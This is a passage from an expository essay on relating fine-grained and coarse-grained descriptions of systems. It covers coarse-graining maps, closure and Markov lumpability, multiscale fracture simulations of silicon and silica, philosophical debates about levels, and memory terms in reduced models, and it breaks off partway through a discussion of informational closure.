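# Relating fine-grained and coarse-grained descriptions of the same system in science and machine learning

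## Two descriptions of one system and what it means for them to agree

Scientists routinely describe one system at more than one level of detail. A physicist can follow a gas molecule by molecule or by its temperature and pressure, and a climate modeller can treat a cloud as droplets or as a single number for a grid cell many kilometres wide. In *Multilevel Causal Modeling*, Grosse-Wentrup gives the example of a person, who can be modelled at the level of cognition, neurons or biochemistry. An engineer can describe a neural network by the values of its artificial neurons or by the algorithm they carry out. Of any two such descriptions, the more detailed is the fine description, or micro level, and the less detailed is the coarse description, or macro level. Physicists, chemists and climate scientists call the study of links between these descriptions multiscale modelling. The corresponding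 field for causal models is causal abstraction.

People use coarse descriptions because fine ones are too large to measure, too slow to compute or too detailed to understand. Replacing a fine description with a coarse one is safe only if the two agree, and "agree" can mean several things.

### From fine states to coarse states

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues point out in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) that a litre of ideal gas contains about 10²² particles, and that measuring each of them is practically impossible. The fine state x lists every molecule's position and velocity, six numbers per molecule. The coarse state z is two numbers, temperature and pressure. A fixed rule called the coarse-graining map, written C, gives the coarse state from the fine one, so z = C(x). For instance, it calculates the temperature from the molecules' average kinetic energy.

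C is a function, so each fine state has exactly one coarse state. It is also many-to-one, so different fine states can share a coarse state. For example, exchanging the velocities of two identical molecules changes the fine state but not the temperature. As Rosas (2025) notes in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, the coarse state can't change unless the fine state does, but the fine state can change without the coarse one. Philosophers call this relation supervenience.

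The map can also be seen as sorting fine states into blocks, where the coarse description does not distinguish states in the same block. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) gives an example with four fine states, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Reading only the first digit sorts them into two blocks, and reading only the second sorts them into two different blocks. Reading both digits puts each state in its own block, and reading neither puts all four in one block. The choice among these sortings depends on what someone wants to predict or control, not on anything about the four states themselves.

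This freedom makes coarse descriptions easy to produce. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, call merely descriptive levels "cheap", since any arbitrary choice of details to leave out defines one. For example, dropping decimal places from a measurement produces a coarse description that teaches us nothing. A coarse description therefore has to pass a further test to be worth having, and for a system that changes over time, the basic test concerns prediction.

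### The commuting diagram

Suppose that the fine state changes by a rule f, so that x becomes f(x) one step later. A coarse description needs a rule of its own, F, that takes the present coarse state to the next one. Two routes now lead from today's fine state to tomorrow's coarse state. One can let the fine system evolve and then coarse-grain, or coarse-grain first and then apply F. The two descriptions agree about the evolution if both routes arrive at the same place from every starting point:

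C(f(x)) = F(C(x)) for every fine state x.

Mathematicians draw this as a square and say that the diagram commutes:

```
  z  ---F--->  z'
  ^            ^
  C            C
  |            |
  x  ---f--->  x'
```

The formula implies that if two fine states share a coarse state now, they must also share one at the next step. Otherwise F would have to assign two different next states to the same coarse state. When a suitable F exists, the coarse description is closed, meaning that its present state alone determines its next state. For Markov chains, which are systems that jump between states with fixed probabilities, the corresponding condition is called lumpability. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) reserves the word "level" for coarse descriptions that are closed, at least approximately, and uses "scale" for the resolution at which data are recorded.

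Real gases do not satisfy the equation for literally every x. A few freak arrangements, with all the molecules heading for one corner, have the same temperature as an ordinary arrangement and a very different future. What holds is a statement about nearly all fine states of a very large system. For cases like this Atay and colleagues propose measuring the failure by the largest gap between the two routes,

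δ = the largest value of |C(f(x)) − F(C(x))| over a chosen set A of fine states.

They note that δ can be positive for every finite number of parts and still shrink to zero as that number grows. The set A matters as much as δ, and a two-variable example shows why.

### Two tanks of water

Two tanks hold x₁ and x₂ litres, and the coarse variable is the total, z = x₁ + x₂. Each tank keeps 90% of its water per step and loses the rest. The next total is

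z' = 0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂ = 0.9z.

Ten litres become nine whether they are split equally between the two tanks or are all in one. The total volume z therefore follows the rule F(z) = 0.9z, and the diagram commutes exactly.

If the second tank instead leaks faster and keeps only 50%, the next total is 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂. Ten litres become nine if they are all in the first tank, five if they are all in the second, and seven if they are split evenly. The next total can be anything from five to nine litres, so the current total alone doesn't determine it. Both tanks are still deterministic, but an observer who sees only the total would take the system to be partly random.

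One way to handle this is to tolerate some error. The rule z' = 0.7z is wrong by at most 2 litres over all states that hold 10 litres or less, and no other rule does better in the worst case. Another is to restrict A to the states in which the tanks are filled to the same level, where the same rule has no error. A claim that a coarse model is accurate is therefore incomplete without the set of states it covers.

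Another solution is to keep the previous total as well as the current one. Two successive totals determine how the water was divided, and therefore the next total exactly: z'' = 1.4z' − 0.45z. If the total went from 10 to 9, the next is 8.1, and if it went from 10 to 5, the next is 2.5. But the coarse state now holds two numbers, as many as the fine state it was meant to simplify. One can also choose a different coarse variable. The contents of the first tank obey x₁' = 0.9x₁ whatever the second tank does, so this coarse description is closed, but it doesn't give the total.

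The total can follow a rule even if the tanks differ. For example, pipes could connect the tanks so that the first keeps 80% of its water and sends 10% to the second, while the second keeps 60% and sends 30% to the first. Then 90% of each tank's water stays in the system, so z' = 0.9z holds again. In matrix form, with each column showing where one tank's water goes, the next total depends only on the current one exactly when all the columns have the same sum. Rubenstein and colleagues assume the same condition in a theorem on averaging the variables of a linear causal model.

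### Four things that agreement can mean

The diagram compares how the two descriptions evolve. In practice, people also compare their distributions, their responses to interventions, and what is preserved when a state is translated from one description to the other and back. A model can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

Chemists who simulate molecules usually begin with distributions. They want the coarse model to occupy each coarse state as often as the fine model does:

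P(z) = the sum of p(x) over all fine states x with C(x) = z.

In molecular modeling, the exact target is the potential of mean force, an effective energy for the coarse coordinates. According to *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), its equilibrium distribution equals the atomistic distribution passed through the coarse-graining map.

Matching that distribution does not determine how fast the system moves. *Modeling Diffusive Dynamics in Adaptive Resolution Simulation of Liquid Water* (2007) describes a model that replaces each water molecule with a single particle. With the same friction as the atomistic simulation, 5 per picosecond, the coarse water diffused about twice as fast as the atomistic water. Raising the friction to 15 per picosecond made the two diffusion coefficients match. Changing the friction within this range did not affect the coarse water's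 structure or thermodynamics, so coarse models with different frictions can all have the right distribution even though most of them evolve incorrectly.

The error can be much larger than a factor of two. *Thermodynamically Consistent Coarse-Graining of Polymers* (2015) reports that diffusion in coarse polymer models can be several orders of magnitude too fast even when the models reproduce structure and thermodynamics well. Rudzinski's *Recent progress towards chemically-specific coarse-grained simulation models with consistent dynamical properties* (2019) attributes the speed-up to the loss of friction from the discarded atoms and to a smoother energy landscape, which lacks the small barriers those atoms created. Jin, Lee and Voth's *Understanding Dynamics in Coarse-Grained Models* (2023) traces part of the discrepancy in one-particle water models to rotation, which a single round particle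 cannot represent.

A model can also match everything the undisturbed system does and still be wrong about what happens when somebody intervenes. Stating this precisely requires a structural causal model, which consists of variables, an equation that determines each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The room is light if either bulb shines or daylight comes in, and removing the first bulb is the intervention do(B₁ = 0).

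Agreement under interventions is again a commuting square, with an intervention in place of the passage of time. For example, one can work out how heating a gas changes the motion of every molecule and then compute the temperature and pressure, or reason directly about how heating changes the temperature and pressure. The two answers should match. Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse causal model an exact transformation of the fine one if it satisfies a strict version of this requirement.

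*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) presents small cases where the failure is easy to see. In one, noise aside, the true system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2, each directly from x. A mistaken high-level model computes the same m but sets y = 1.5m + 0.5. Substituting for m gives y = 3x + 2, so observation alone cannot distinguish the two. At x = 1, both have m = 3 and y = 5. Forcing m to 10 leaves y at 5 in the true system, because m does not cause y, but changes y to 15.5 in the mistaken model.

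The remaining comparison starts from the coarse description. Many applications need fine detail that a coarse model does not supply, so they use a generator G to produce a fine state from a coarse state z. G should at least satisfy C(G(z)) = z, meaning that coarse-graining the generated state returns z. Going from fine to coarse and back generally cannot recover the original fine state, because C is many-to-one. For example, volumes of nine litres and one litre total ten litres, but so do five and five, so the split cannot be recovered from the total.

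The tanks show that the round trip has little to do with evolution. For the unequal pair, let G divide any total evenly. Ten litres become five and five, which add up to ten, so G passes the test. But if the real tanks hold nine and one, their next total is 8.6 litres, while the generated state leads to 7. Conversely, the equal pair has an exact rule for its total, but a generator that draws the contents of each tank separately may turn ten litres into six and five, which add up to eleven and fail the test. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) argues that a usable coarse-graining needs both a small error in the coarse evolution and coarse states that represent well enough the fine states they summarise.

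### Information and learned variables

Much of the work on closure and on neural networks uses a few quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable X measures uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other on average. If Palessandro's four states are equally likely, the fine state has an entropy of two bits. Reading the first digit leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the coarse state keeps one of the two bits and discards the other. Atay and colleagues also use mutual information to determine whether the discarded bit matters for the coarse state's future.

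A latent variable is one that a model uses internally but nobody observes directly. If the tanks were behind a wall and we could read only a noisy meter on the outflow pipe, the two water levels would be latent and the meter readings observed. In machine learning, latent variables often have no obvious meaning. A model learns a representation when training, rather than a person, determines how its internal variables encode its inputs. In a neural network, these variables are the activations, the numbers that the artificial neurons produce for a given input. An encoding that gives different inputs the same activations is a learned coarse-graining map.

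Researchers often examine a learned representation by probing, which means training a simple classifier or regression to predict some quantity from the activations. Méloux and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not what the network does with it.

### The order of the work

Anyone relating two descriptions of a system first has to decide which levels to model and whether linking them is worth the effort. The next step is to choose the coarse variables and check that the coarse state predicts its own future, since a failed check is often a reason to choose again. The way to build the coarse model varies by field. Chemists fit effective energies to atomistic data, while fluid and climate modellers add terms for the scales that their grids cannot resolve. Going from the coarse description back to a fine one requires filling in detail that adds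 up to the correct coarse values, and a single trained model that has to run at several resolutions must give compatible answers at all of them. Matching interventions is harder than matching undisturbed behaviour, so it comes later, first between two causal models, then between a neural network and an algorithm, and then between models that do not share their variables. The last step is to test the proposed relation in ways that a wrong one would fail.

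## Deciding which levels to model and whether to link them

A modeller with two descriptions of a system can use one of them alone, run the fine model first and pass its results to the coarse one (sequential coupling), or run both together so that they exchange information (concurrent coupling). The choice depends mostly on how much information has to pass between the levels, and in which direction.

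Fracture is a standard test case because every level seems to matter. A crack in a silicon crystal advances when bonds break between the atoms at its tip, a process described by quantum mechanics. The force that breaks them comes from a load on the whole slab, which the surrounding material carries to the tip as elastic strain. Each broken bond moves the tip, and the strain field moves with it.

### One level alone, or one after the other

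Modelling a single level avoids errors from linking levels, but that level has to contain everything that matters. Continuum mechanics has no smallest length, so it offers no natural account of how a material breaks, as Abraham, Broughton and colleagues (1998) point out in *Spanning the continuum to quantum length scales in a dynamic simulation of brittle fracture*. Simulated atoms do separate, but only as realistically as allowed by their interatomic potential, the function that gives their energy from their positions. Quantum simulations are more reliable but need far more computation. Csányi, Albaret and colleagues, in *Learn on the fly*, put their usual limit at hundreds of atoms, while capturing the larger-scale behaviour can take hundreds of thousands.

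If processes at different scales barely affect each other, they can be modelled separately. Rice (2024), in *Beyond Reduction and Emergence*, describes a study of how vegetation responds to extra carbon dioxide. Individual leaves soon use less water, but over decades the plant cover grows and uses more. The modellers calculated the medium-term response by holding rooting depth and perennial cover fixed, and the long-term response by letting everything adapt over 30 years.

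Sequential coupling suits cases where the coarse model lacks only a few numbers. The mathematician Weinan E (2010) gives the example of gas dynamics, where modellers use kinetic theory to tabulate how a gas's pressure depends on its state, then look up the values while solving the coarse equations. The amount of computation depends mainly on the table's size. If the missing quantity depends on m variables and each takes n values, the fine model has to run nᵐ times. A concurrent simulation on a d-dimensional grid with n points per side needs nᵈ fine calculations for each sweep of the grid. E concludes that concurrent coupling takes less computation when m is greater than d. With n = 100, a three-dimensional grid needs a million calculations, a two-variable table needs ten thousand, and a six-variable table needs a trillion. However, a concurrent simulation repeats its sweep at every time step,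 while a table can be reused. Tables with carefully spaced entries also remain feasible up to about eight or ten variables.

The table also has to include the right variables. Guren, Bore and colleagues (2026), in *Energy dissipation at the atomic scale explains how fracture energy depends on crack velocity*, simulated cracks in silica glass and found that the energy stored in the broken material rose by up to 33% as cracks sped up, even before they began to branch. For the total energy that a steadily moving crack consumes in a thin strip, including heat, they derive

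Γ(v) = Γ₀ / (1 − (v/v_R)²),

where v is the crack's speed and v_R the speed of waves along the solid's surface. Branching began at 0.72 v_R, where the formula gives about 2.1 times Γ₀. A continuum model that received only the slow-crack value would miss this increase, but a table with one variable could supply it.

It is hard to know in advance which conditions a crack's tip will meet as the crack speeds up and slows down in a slab of arbitrary shape. Bernstein (2004), in *Multiscale Simulations of Fracture in Silicon*, gives this as the main reason for simulating the levels together.

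### Three levels in one silicon crack

In 1998, Abraham and colleagues divided a notched silicon slab into regions and used a different model in each. Far from the crack, a continuum model followed 258,048 mesh points on each side. Nearer the crack, 1,032,192 atoms moved under a classical potential. At one crack tip, a simplified quantum method called tight binding handled about 280 atoms, and the program moved this region every ten time steps to keep up with the crack. The whole slab represented about 11.1 million atoms.

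To join the atomic and continuum models, the researchers shrank the mesh to atomic spacing at the boundary and averaged the two models' interactions across it. Where the quantum region cut through bonds, they capped the loose ends with artificial hydrogen atoms. They also made sure that all three models had the same elastic constants, which measure stiffness under small strains. Stress waves passed from the atoms into the continuum with no visible reflection. This matters because reflected waves can disturb the crack and, as E notes, even melt the simulated crystal.

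The crack had two tips, only one of which had a quantum region, and both advanced in almost the same way. Abraham and colleagues took this as a sign that the join was reliable. Bernstein, a co-author, later concluded that the quantum region had hardly affected the results, which were wrong. The simulated cracks were blunt and surrounded by disorder, and they needed 8 to 130 joules per square metre to advance. Experiments give about 2.5, close to the theoretical minimum, which is the energy of the two new surfaces. The joins could therefore be smooth even when the simulation modelled the physics at the tip poorly.

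Bernstein then calculated the quantum forces more accurately and dropped the continuum region. If each femtosecond of simulated time takes 100 seconds to compute, a week of computing covers about 6 picoseconds. Sound travels about 24 nanometres through silicon in that time, so material further away can't affect the crack tip, and the simulation can represent all the relevant material as atoms. With about 50,000 atoms treated classically and 1,000 to 2,000 treated quantum mechanically, the crack left an atomically smooth surface and needed almost exactly the theoretical minimum energy. The crack had moved at a similar speed in the earlier, wrong simulations, so matching the measured speed had been a weak test.

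### Trouble at the joins

Joining an atomistic model to a continuum model can create spurious forces. In a row of evenly spaced atoms, each bonded to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, the pulls from left and right cancel, so no atom should move. Suppose the right half is now modelled as a continuum, which estimates the length of each second-neighbour bond by doubling the adjacent gap between atoms. If we assign each atom half the energy of its bonds, add the energies of the two halves and calculate the forces from the total, the contributions no longer cancel near the join. A net force acts on each of four atoms there, half as strong as the pull of a second-neighbour bond.

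Researchers call these ghost forces. According to *Theory-based Benchmarking of the Blended Force-Based Quasicontinuum Method* (2013), methods that combine energies in this way can produce them even when the material is uniformly strained. To avoid them, the paper blends the two models' forces instead of their energies across a transition zone. In two dimensions, even a narrow zone made the combined model almost as stable as the fully atomistic one.

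When forces are combined, the mixed system may have no well-defined total energy, a drawback Bernstein accepted in the second silicon scheme. Csányi and colleagues add that using forces from different models directly can violate the rule that action equals reaction. They instead keep adjusting the parameters of one classical potential so that it reproduces the quantum forces near the tip and the classical forces elsewhere. Energy still drifts slightly, and a simulated heat bath absorbs the drift, which is acceptable unless heat exchange affects the quantity being measured.

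They tested the scheme on the movement of a missing atom through a 215-atom silicon crystal, a problem small enough for a full quantum calculation. The hybrid gave a diffusion coefficient of 2.1 ± 0.4 millionths of a square centimetre per second. The full quantum calculation gave 2.3 ± 0.2, and the classical potential alone gave 34. When they used a different quantum model, the hybrid's result agreed with that model instead. The test therefore checks how well the scheme joins the two levels, not whether the quantum model is right about silicon. *A unified framework and performance benchmark of fourteen multiscale atomistic/continuum coupling methods* similarly describes the aim of atom-to-continuum coupling as reproducing a fully atomistic simulation with less computation.

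The faster model only has to be accurate where it is used. Birks, Swinburne and Kermode (2025), in *Efficient and Accurate Spatial Mixing of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials for Materials Science*, fitted a simple silicon potential to a slower one. The simple potential's typical energy error was about 2,000 millielectronvolts on a broad range of structures, but only 0.21 millielectronvolts on the near-perfect crystal it was meant to describe. They also forced it to match the slower potential's elastic constants. In an 8,000-atom crystal with one missing atom, using the slower potential only around the vacancy, rather than throughout, changed the energy barrier to the vacancy's movement from 0.0543 to 0.0548 electronvolts and made the calculation about five times faster.

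### How machine-learned potentials changed the choice

Potentials trained on quantum calculations have made it much easier to model a whole system atom by atom. *ACEpotentials.jl* (2023) reports using one to simulate a crack in silicon with 1,586 atoms. The crack began to advance at 1.0 ± 0.02 times the theoretical minimum load, and the test took about half an hour on a workstation. Guren and colleagues simulated 12.3 million atoms of silica glass, more than the 1998 silicon simulation represented using three levels. They found a critical stress intensity, a measure of the load at which a crack starts to run, of 0.763 MPa√m, compared with 0.798 in experiments.

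Large systems matter for how a crack front advances, as well as for the distant load. *A general-purpose atomic cluster expansion interatomic potential for niobium* (2026) explains that a short section of the front usually moves forward first, and the step then spreads sideways. The earlier silicon slabs were only about a nanometre thick, which left little room for this.

These simulations are also a form of sequential coupling, although they look single-level, because quantum calculations supply the potential. Guren and colleagues trained their potential on 1,982 structures. The forces depend on thousands of coordinates, a situation in which E expected tabulation to fail. Learning succeeds here because an atom's energy depends mainly on its near neighbours, within 6 ångströms for the computationally demanding silicon potential of Birks and colleagues, so a potential trained on small structures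 can work in large ones. Concurrent coupling is still useful when only a small region needs the more computationally demanding model, or when the process lasts longer than a fully atomistic simulation can run.

### Whether the coarse level is only a convenience

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a coarse description is more than a stopgap, as it may seem to be if computers can follow twelve million atoms. Their positions imply different advice for modellers.

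Ernest Nagel held that one theory reduces to another when its laws can be derived from the other's, using bridge laws that connect their vocabularies. For example, the bridge law that a gas's temperature is proportional to its molecules' average kinetic energy lets one derive the ideal gas law from mechanics and some statistical assumptions. In the commuting diagram, the bridge law specifies C, and the reduction derives F from f and C. A modeller who follows Nagel will try to derive the coarse rule before fitting one to data.

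Jerry Fodor objected in 1974 that many coarse kinds have no manageable bridge law. Money can be coins, banknotes or strings of shells, and a physical description of everything that counts as money would be an endless list. This multiple realisability suggests building and testing the coarse model in its own terms, but it doesn't make derivation impossible. The same total amount of water can be divided between two tanks in countless ways, yet the rule for the total can be derived in one line if both tanks leak at the same rate. The case for modelling the coarse level separately is strongest when the fine states in a block have nothing in common that anyone can write down.

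Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is more radical. Kim argues that if the fine state is sufficient to cause an effect, and the coarse state is not identical to the fine state, then the coarse state does not cause that effect, unless such effects routinely have two sufficient causes. A modeller persuaded by this would use coarse variables only to summarise the fine state and would look for causes only in the fine model.

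Stephen Yablo replied that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for it and no more. In Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's redness is a better candidate for the cause than its specific shade, because any other shade of red would have worked too. Robertson and Wilson list proportionality among the main reasons philosophers give for preferring higher-level explanations. For a modeller, it means choosing the coarsest variable that still captures every difference relevant to the effect.

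James Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance makes this testable. Given the coarse variable, further fine detail should make no difference to the effect. For an effect Y, this means that

P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | do(X = x′)) whenever C(x) = C(x′).

The split of water between the two tanks passes this test only if the tanks leak equally. Formal causal abstraction extends this kind of test from a single effect to whole models.

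The answer can also depend on the effect. In the silicon simulations, changing the model of the tip had little effect on the crack's speed but a large effect on the energy it consumed. Kim could accept all of this and still insist that the atoms are the real causes. That disagreement doesn't affect the choice of variables, but if a coarse variable fails the irrelevance test, it has to change.

### Behaviour that depends on several scales

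Robert Batterman's objection to bottom-up derivation starts from materials such as steel, which have grains and defects at scales between the atoms and the beam. How a beam bends or cracks depends on this structure, and simply averaging over atoms loses it. For instance, a block might be made of layers of two materials in equal amounts, one with stiffness 100 and the other with stiffness 1. If we ignore sideways contraction, the block's stiffness along the layers is the ordinary average, 50.5. Across the layers it is 2/(1/100 + 1/1), or about 2, which is about 25 times lower for the same ingredients.

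To address this concern, Rice advises looking for structure at intermediate scales before averaging, and checking whether that structure varies from place to place. Rice discusses a study of spider silk that models a small representative block of protein crystal and repeats it along the fibre. The predicted stiffness can then be compared directly with measurements.

Alexander Franklin defends reductionism by replying that a model can draw on several scales without any of them being irreducible. We can explain the intermediate structures in terms of smaller scales, then use them to explain the beam. The layered block fits this reply, since the positions of the atoms determine where the layers are. So do the silica simulations, in which the atoms themselves carry the strain to the crack tip. But the researchers still had to choose the notch, the shape of the strip and the stretching, which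 no law about atoms specifies. Batterman's argument is therefore good guidance on what a model must include, but weaker support for the claim that the included structure can't be explained in terms of smaller scales.

### Whether to speak of levels at all

Christian List's general framework treats levels as descriptions connected by maps from finer to coarser. The maps can be chained, each level maps to itself, and at most one map runs from any level to another. The levels need not all fall in a single order from fine to coarse. With the four two-digit states, for example, reading only the first digit and reading only the second give two coarse levels, neither of which determines the other. Robertson and Wilson point out that ordering levels by physical size can't represent such cases, because any two sizes can be ranked.

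Angela Potochnik argues that opponents of reduction should stop talking about levels. The word suggests that size, composition and explanatory role all sort the world into the same layers, and often they don't. For example, the quantum, atomic and continuum models in the silicon simulation cover adjacent regions of one slab, yet people describe them as three levels. Where the atomic and continuum models meet, the mesh spacing equals the atomic spacing, so the two models differ there in their physics but not in their resolution.

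A modeller can use both ideas. List's framework requires an explicit map and provides a check, since mapping the quantum description to the continuum through the atomic one should give the same result as mapping it directly. Matching the elastic constants of all three models was a limited version of that check. Potochnik's criticism is a reason to state what changes at each join, whether that is the size of the region, the parts it contains or the forces between them.

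## Checking that the coarse state predicts its own future

For a deterministic system, one counterexample shows that a coarse description isn't closed, as with the total in the unequal tanks. If the fine system is random, a single fine state can lead to several coarse states, so the test has to compare probabilities.

### Grouping the states of a Markov chain

If we group the states of a Markov chain and record only the group, the sequence of groups may not be a Markov chain, because the next group can depend on more than the present one. The chain is strongly lumpable for a given grouping if all the fine states in a group have the same probability of moving to any given other group. Atay and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook weather chain. The chance of sun tomorrow is the same after rain as after snow, so we can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" and predict sunshine just as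 well.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a larger example, the Ehrenfest model of a gas. Its n molecules occupy two connected chambers, and at each step a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, z falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Neither probability depends on which molecules are in which chamber. For 40 molecules, about 1.1 trillion fine states reduce to 41 coarse ones, and the future of z is as predictable from z alone as from the fine state. Symmetry explains why this works. Atay and colleagues show that if rearranging the fine states leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged, we can group the states that the rearrangements turn into one another.

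Weak lumpability only requires the grouped process to be Markov for at least one starting distribution, rather than for all of them. A chain with three states shows the difference. States A1 and A2 form group A, and B is on its own. The table gives the probability of each move, with two versions of the row for B.

| From | To A1 | To A2 | To B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
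| B, first version | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B, second version | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Strong lumpability fails in both versions, because A1 moves to B with probability 0.3 and A2 with probability 0.5.

In the first version, a chain that enters A from B is equally likely to be in A1 or A2, so its chance of leaving at the next step is the average of 0.3 and 0.5, which is 0.4. The chain has a 0.3 chance of staying in A and ending up in A1, and the same chance for A2, so if it stays, it is still equally likely to be in either state. Its chance of leaving therefore remains 0.4 however long it has been in A. *Lumpings of Algebraic Markov Chains arise from Subquotients* (2015) gives a general condition that covers this case. Each group must have a fixed probability distribution over its fine states, and one step from any group's distribution must produce a weighted average of these distributions. The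 result depends on how the chain starts, because a chain that starts in A1 has a 0.3 chance of leaving at its first step.

In the second version, a chain arriving from B is in A1 with probability 0.75, so it leaves A at the next step with probability 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.35. If it stays, the probability that it is in A1 falls to about 0.615, and the chance of leaving rises to about 0.377. If it stays again, the chance is 0.389, and it continues to rise towards 0.4 with each further step in A. Knowing that the chain is in A is no longer enough to predict its chance of leaving, which also depends on how long it has been there.

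Exact lumpability is rare. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) notes that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense" among all chains, roughly meaning that almost any small change to the transition probabilities destroys the property. *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026) credits Gurvits and Ledoux with an algebraic test for weak lumpability. A chain estimated from data will almost never pass such a test exactly, so the practical question is how much the discarded detail matters.

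### How discarded variables come back as memory and noise

The tanks that keep 90% and 50% of their water show where the memory comes from. Let z be the total and d the first tank's contents minus the second's. Then

z' = 0.7z + 0.2d and d' = 0.2z + 0.7d.

An observer who sees only z can eliminate d by substituting its equation into itself repeatedly. After n steps this gives

zₙ₊₁ = 0.7zₙ + 0.04(zₙ₋₁ + 0.7zₙ₋₂ + 0.7²zₙ₋₃ + …) + 0.2 × 0.7ⁿ × d₀,

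where the sum goes back to the starting total, z₀. The first term depends on the present total. The second depends on earlier totals, because past totals influenced the difference and the difference still influences the total. The third depends on the initial difference, which the observer can't see and has to treat as noise. If the tanks start with nine litres and one, the totals are 10 and 8.6, and the formula gives the next as 6.02 + 0.4 + 1.12 = 7.54 litres, which is correct.

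The physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig found the general form of this result. Widder and Schilling (2026), in *Generalised Langevin Dynamics*, write it as

dzₜ/dt = e^(tL) PLz + ∫₀ᵗ e^(sL) PL e^((t−s)QL) QLz ds + e^(tQL) QLz.

Here L is the operator that turns any function of the fine state into its rate of change, and e^(tL) carries a function forward by time t. The projection P keeps the part of a function that the coarse variables can express, and Q = 1 − P keeps the rest. The three terms are the drift, the memory and the fluctuating force, and they correspond to the three terms for the tanks. In Mori's version, P keeps only linear functions of the coarse variables. For one coarse variable the equation then simplifies to

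dz/dt = az(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t−s) z(s) ds + F(t),

where a is a constant, K sets how strongly each past moment counts and F is the fluctuating force. Zwanzig's version allows nonlinear functions, and its drift comes from a free energy. Widder and Schilling warn that the mathematics behind Zwanzig's version is incomplete, since nobody has established that the evolution under QL has a unique solution in general.

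The equation by itself saves no computation, because its last two terms still contain the evolution of the discarded variables. *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) concludes that a reduced model must either approximate the memory or convincingly justify neglecting it.

Chorin and Stinis, in *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory*, show how a model that leaves out both memory and noise can fail. They took two oscillators with a nonlinear coupling, kept the position and momentum of one, and averaged the equations of motion over the other. The averaged system has exactly the right equilibrium distribution for the variables it keeps. At first, it also predicts their average better than a model that sets the missing variables to zero. But it oscillates forever, while the true average decays as the initial information loses its predictive value.

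Memory is easiest to drop when the discarded variables change much faster than the retained ones. *Multi-level Dynamical Systems* (2012) explains that the discarded variables then lose their correlations quickly, so the noise becomes white (uncorrelated from one moment to the next) and the memory becomes negligible. Suppose a pump mixed the tanks so well that only a tenth of the difference remained after each step. The memory weights would then shrink tenfold per step instead of by 30%. If the total also changed slowly, the few past totals with significant weight would be almost equal to the present one, and a small correction to the coefficient of zₙ could replace them. Weak coupling between the retained and discarded variables can also help. According to *Machine learning memory kernels as closure for non-Markovian stochastic processes* (2019), treating the leftover term as a random process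 requires either weak coupling or this difference in speed.

The size of the memory term also depends on which coarse variable we choose. If we follow the first tank instead of the total, the term is exactly zero because the second tank never affects the first. Widder and Schilling construct projections onto slow and fast variables that have the same property, and conclude that the "memory" term measures coupling, which need not involve memory.

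### How memory shows in data

The simplest check is to split the data by the previous coarse state and see whether predictions from the present state change. A second check is to fit a Markov model to single steps and test its predictions over several steps. In the second version of the three-state chain, a long record would give an average probability of 0.373 for leaving A in one step. The fitted model would predict that a system now in A has a probability of 0.691 of being in A two steps later, while the true probability is 0.683.

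The first two chances of leaving A, 0.35 and 0.377, are so close that it would take about 3,250 visits to A for the gap between them to reach twice its standard error. A short record that looks Markov is therefore weak evidence of closure.

For moving particles, researchers often look at the velocity autocorrelation, which measures how strongly a particle's velocity now is related to its velocity some time later. For a free particle with memoryless friction, it decays exponentially, so a different shape suggests memory. *DiffGLE* (2024) learns the memory by adjusting a coarse simulation until its velocity autocorrelation matches that of a reference simulation. Its test systems include water, carbon dioxide and a star-shaped polymer.

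All of these checks use only coarse data, so they can't detect a weakly lumpable chain's dependence on fine detail. In the first version of the three-state chain, every record of A and B looks Markov, but knowing whether the system is in A1 or A2 would improve predictions of its next move.

### Causal states and three kinds of closure

If history matters, a modeller needs to know which parts of it to keep. In computational mechanics, the study of how much of a process's past affects its future, two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states are the coarsest summary of the past that loses no predictive power, and they always form a Markov process. Together with their transition probabilities, they are called an ε-machine.

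In the second version of the three-state chain, the coarse record has infinitely many causal states ("in B", "in A for one step", "in A for two steps" and so on), because the chance of leaving A keeps changing with each step spent there. The fine chain has only three causal states, so discarding detail has made the exact predictive model larger.

Rosas and colleagues compare two ways of predicting a coarse process. The first groups coarse histories by the coarse future they predict, which gives the ε-machine of the coarse process. The second groups fine histories by the coarse future they predict, which gives what they call the υ-machine. They then define three kinds of closure.

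A coarse process is informationally closed if fine history adds nothing to coarse history when predicting the coarse future:

I(fine past; coarse future) = I(coarse past; coarse future).

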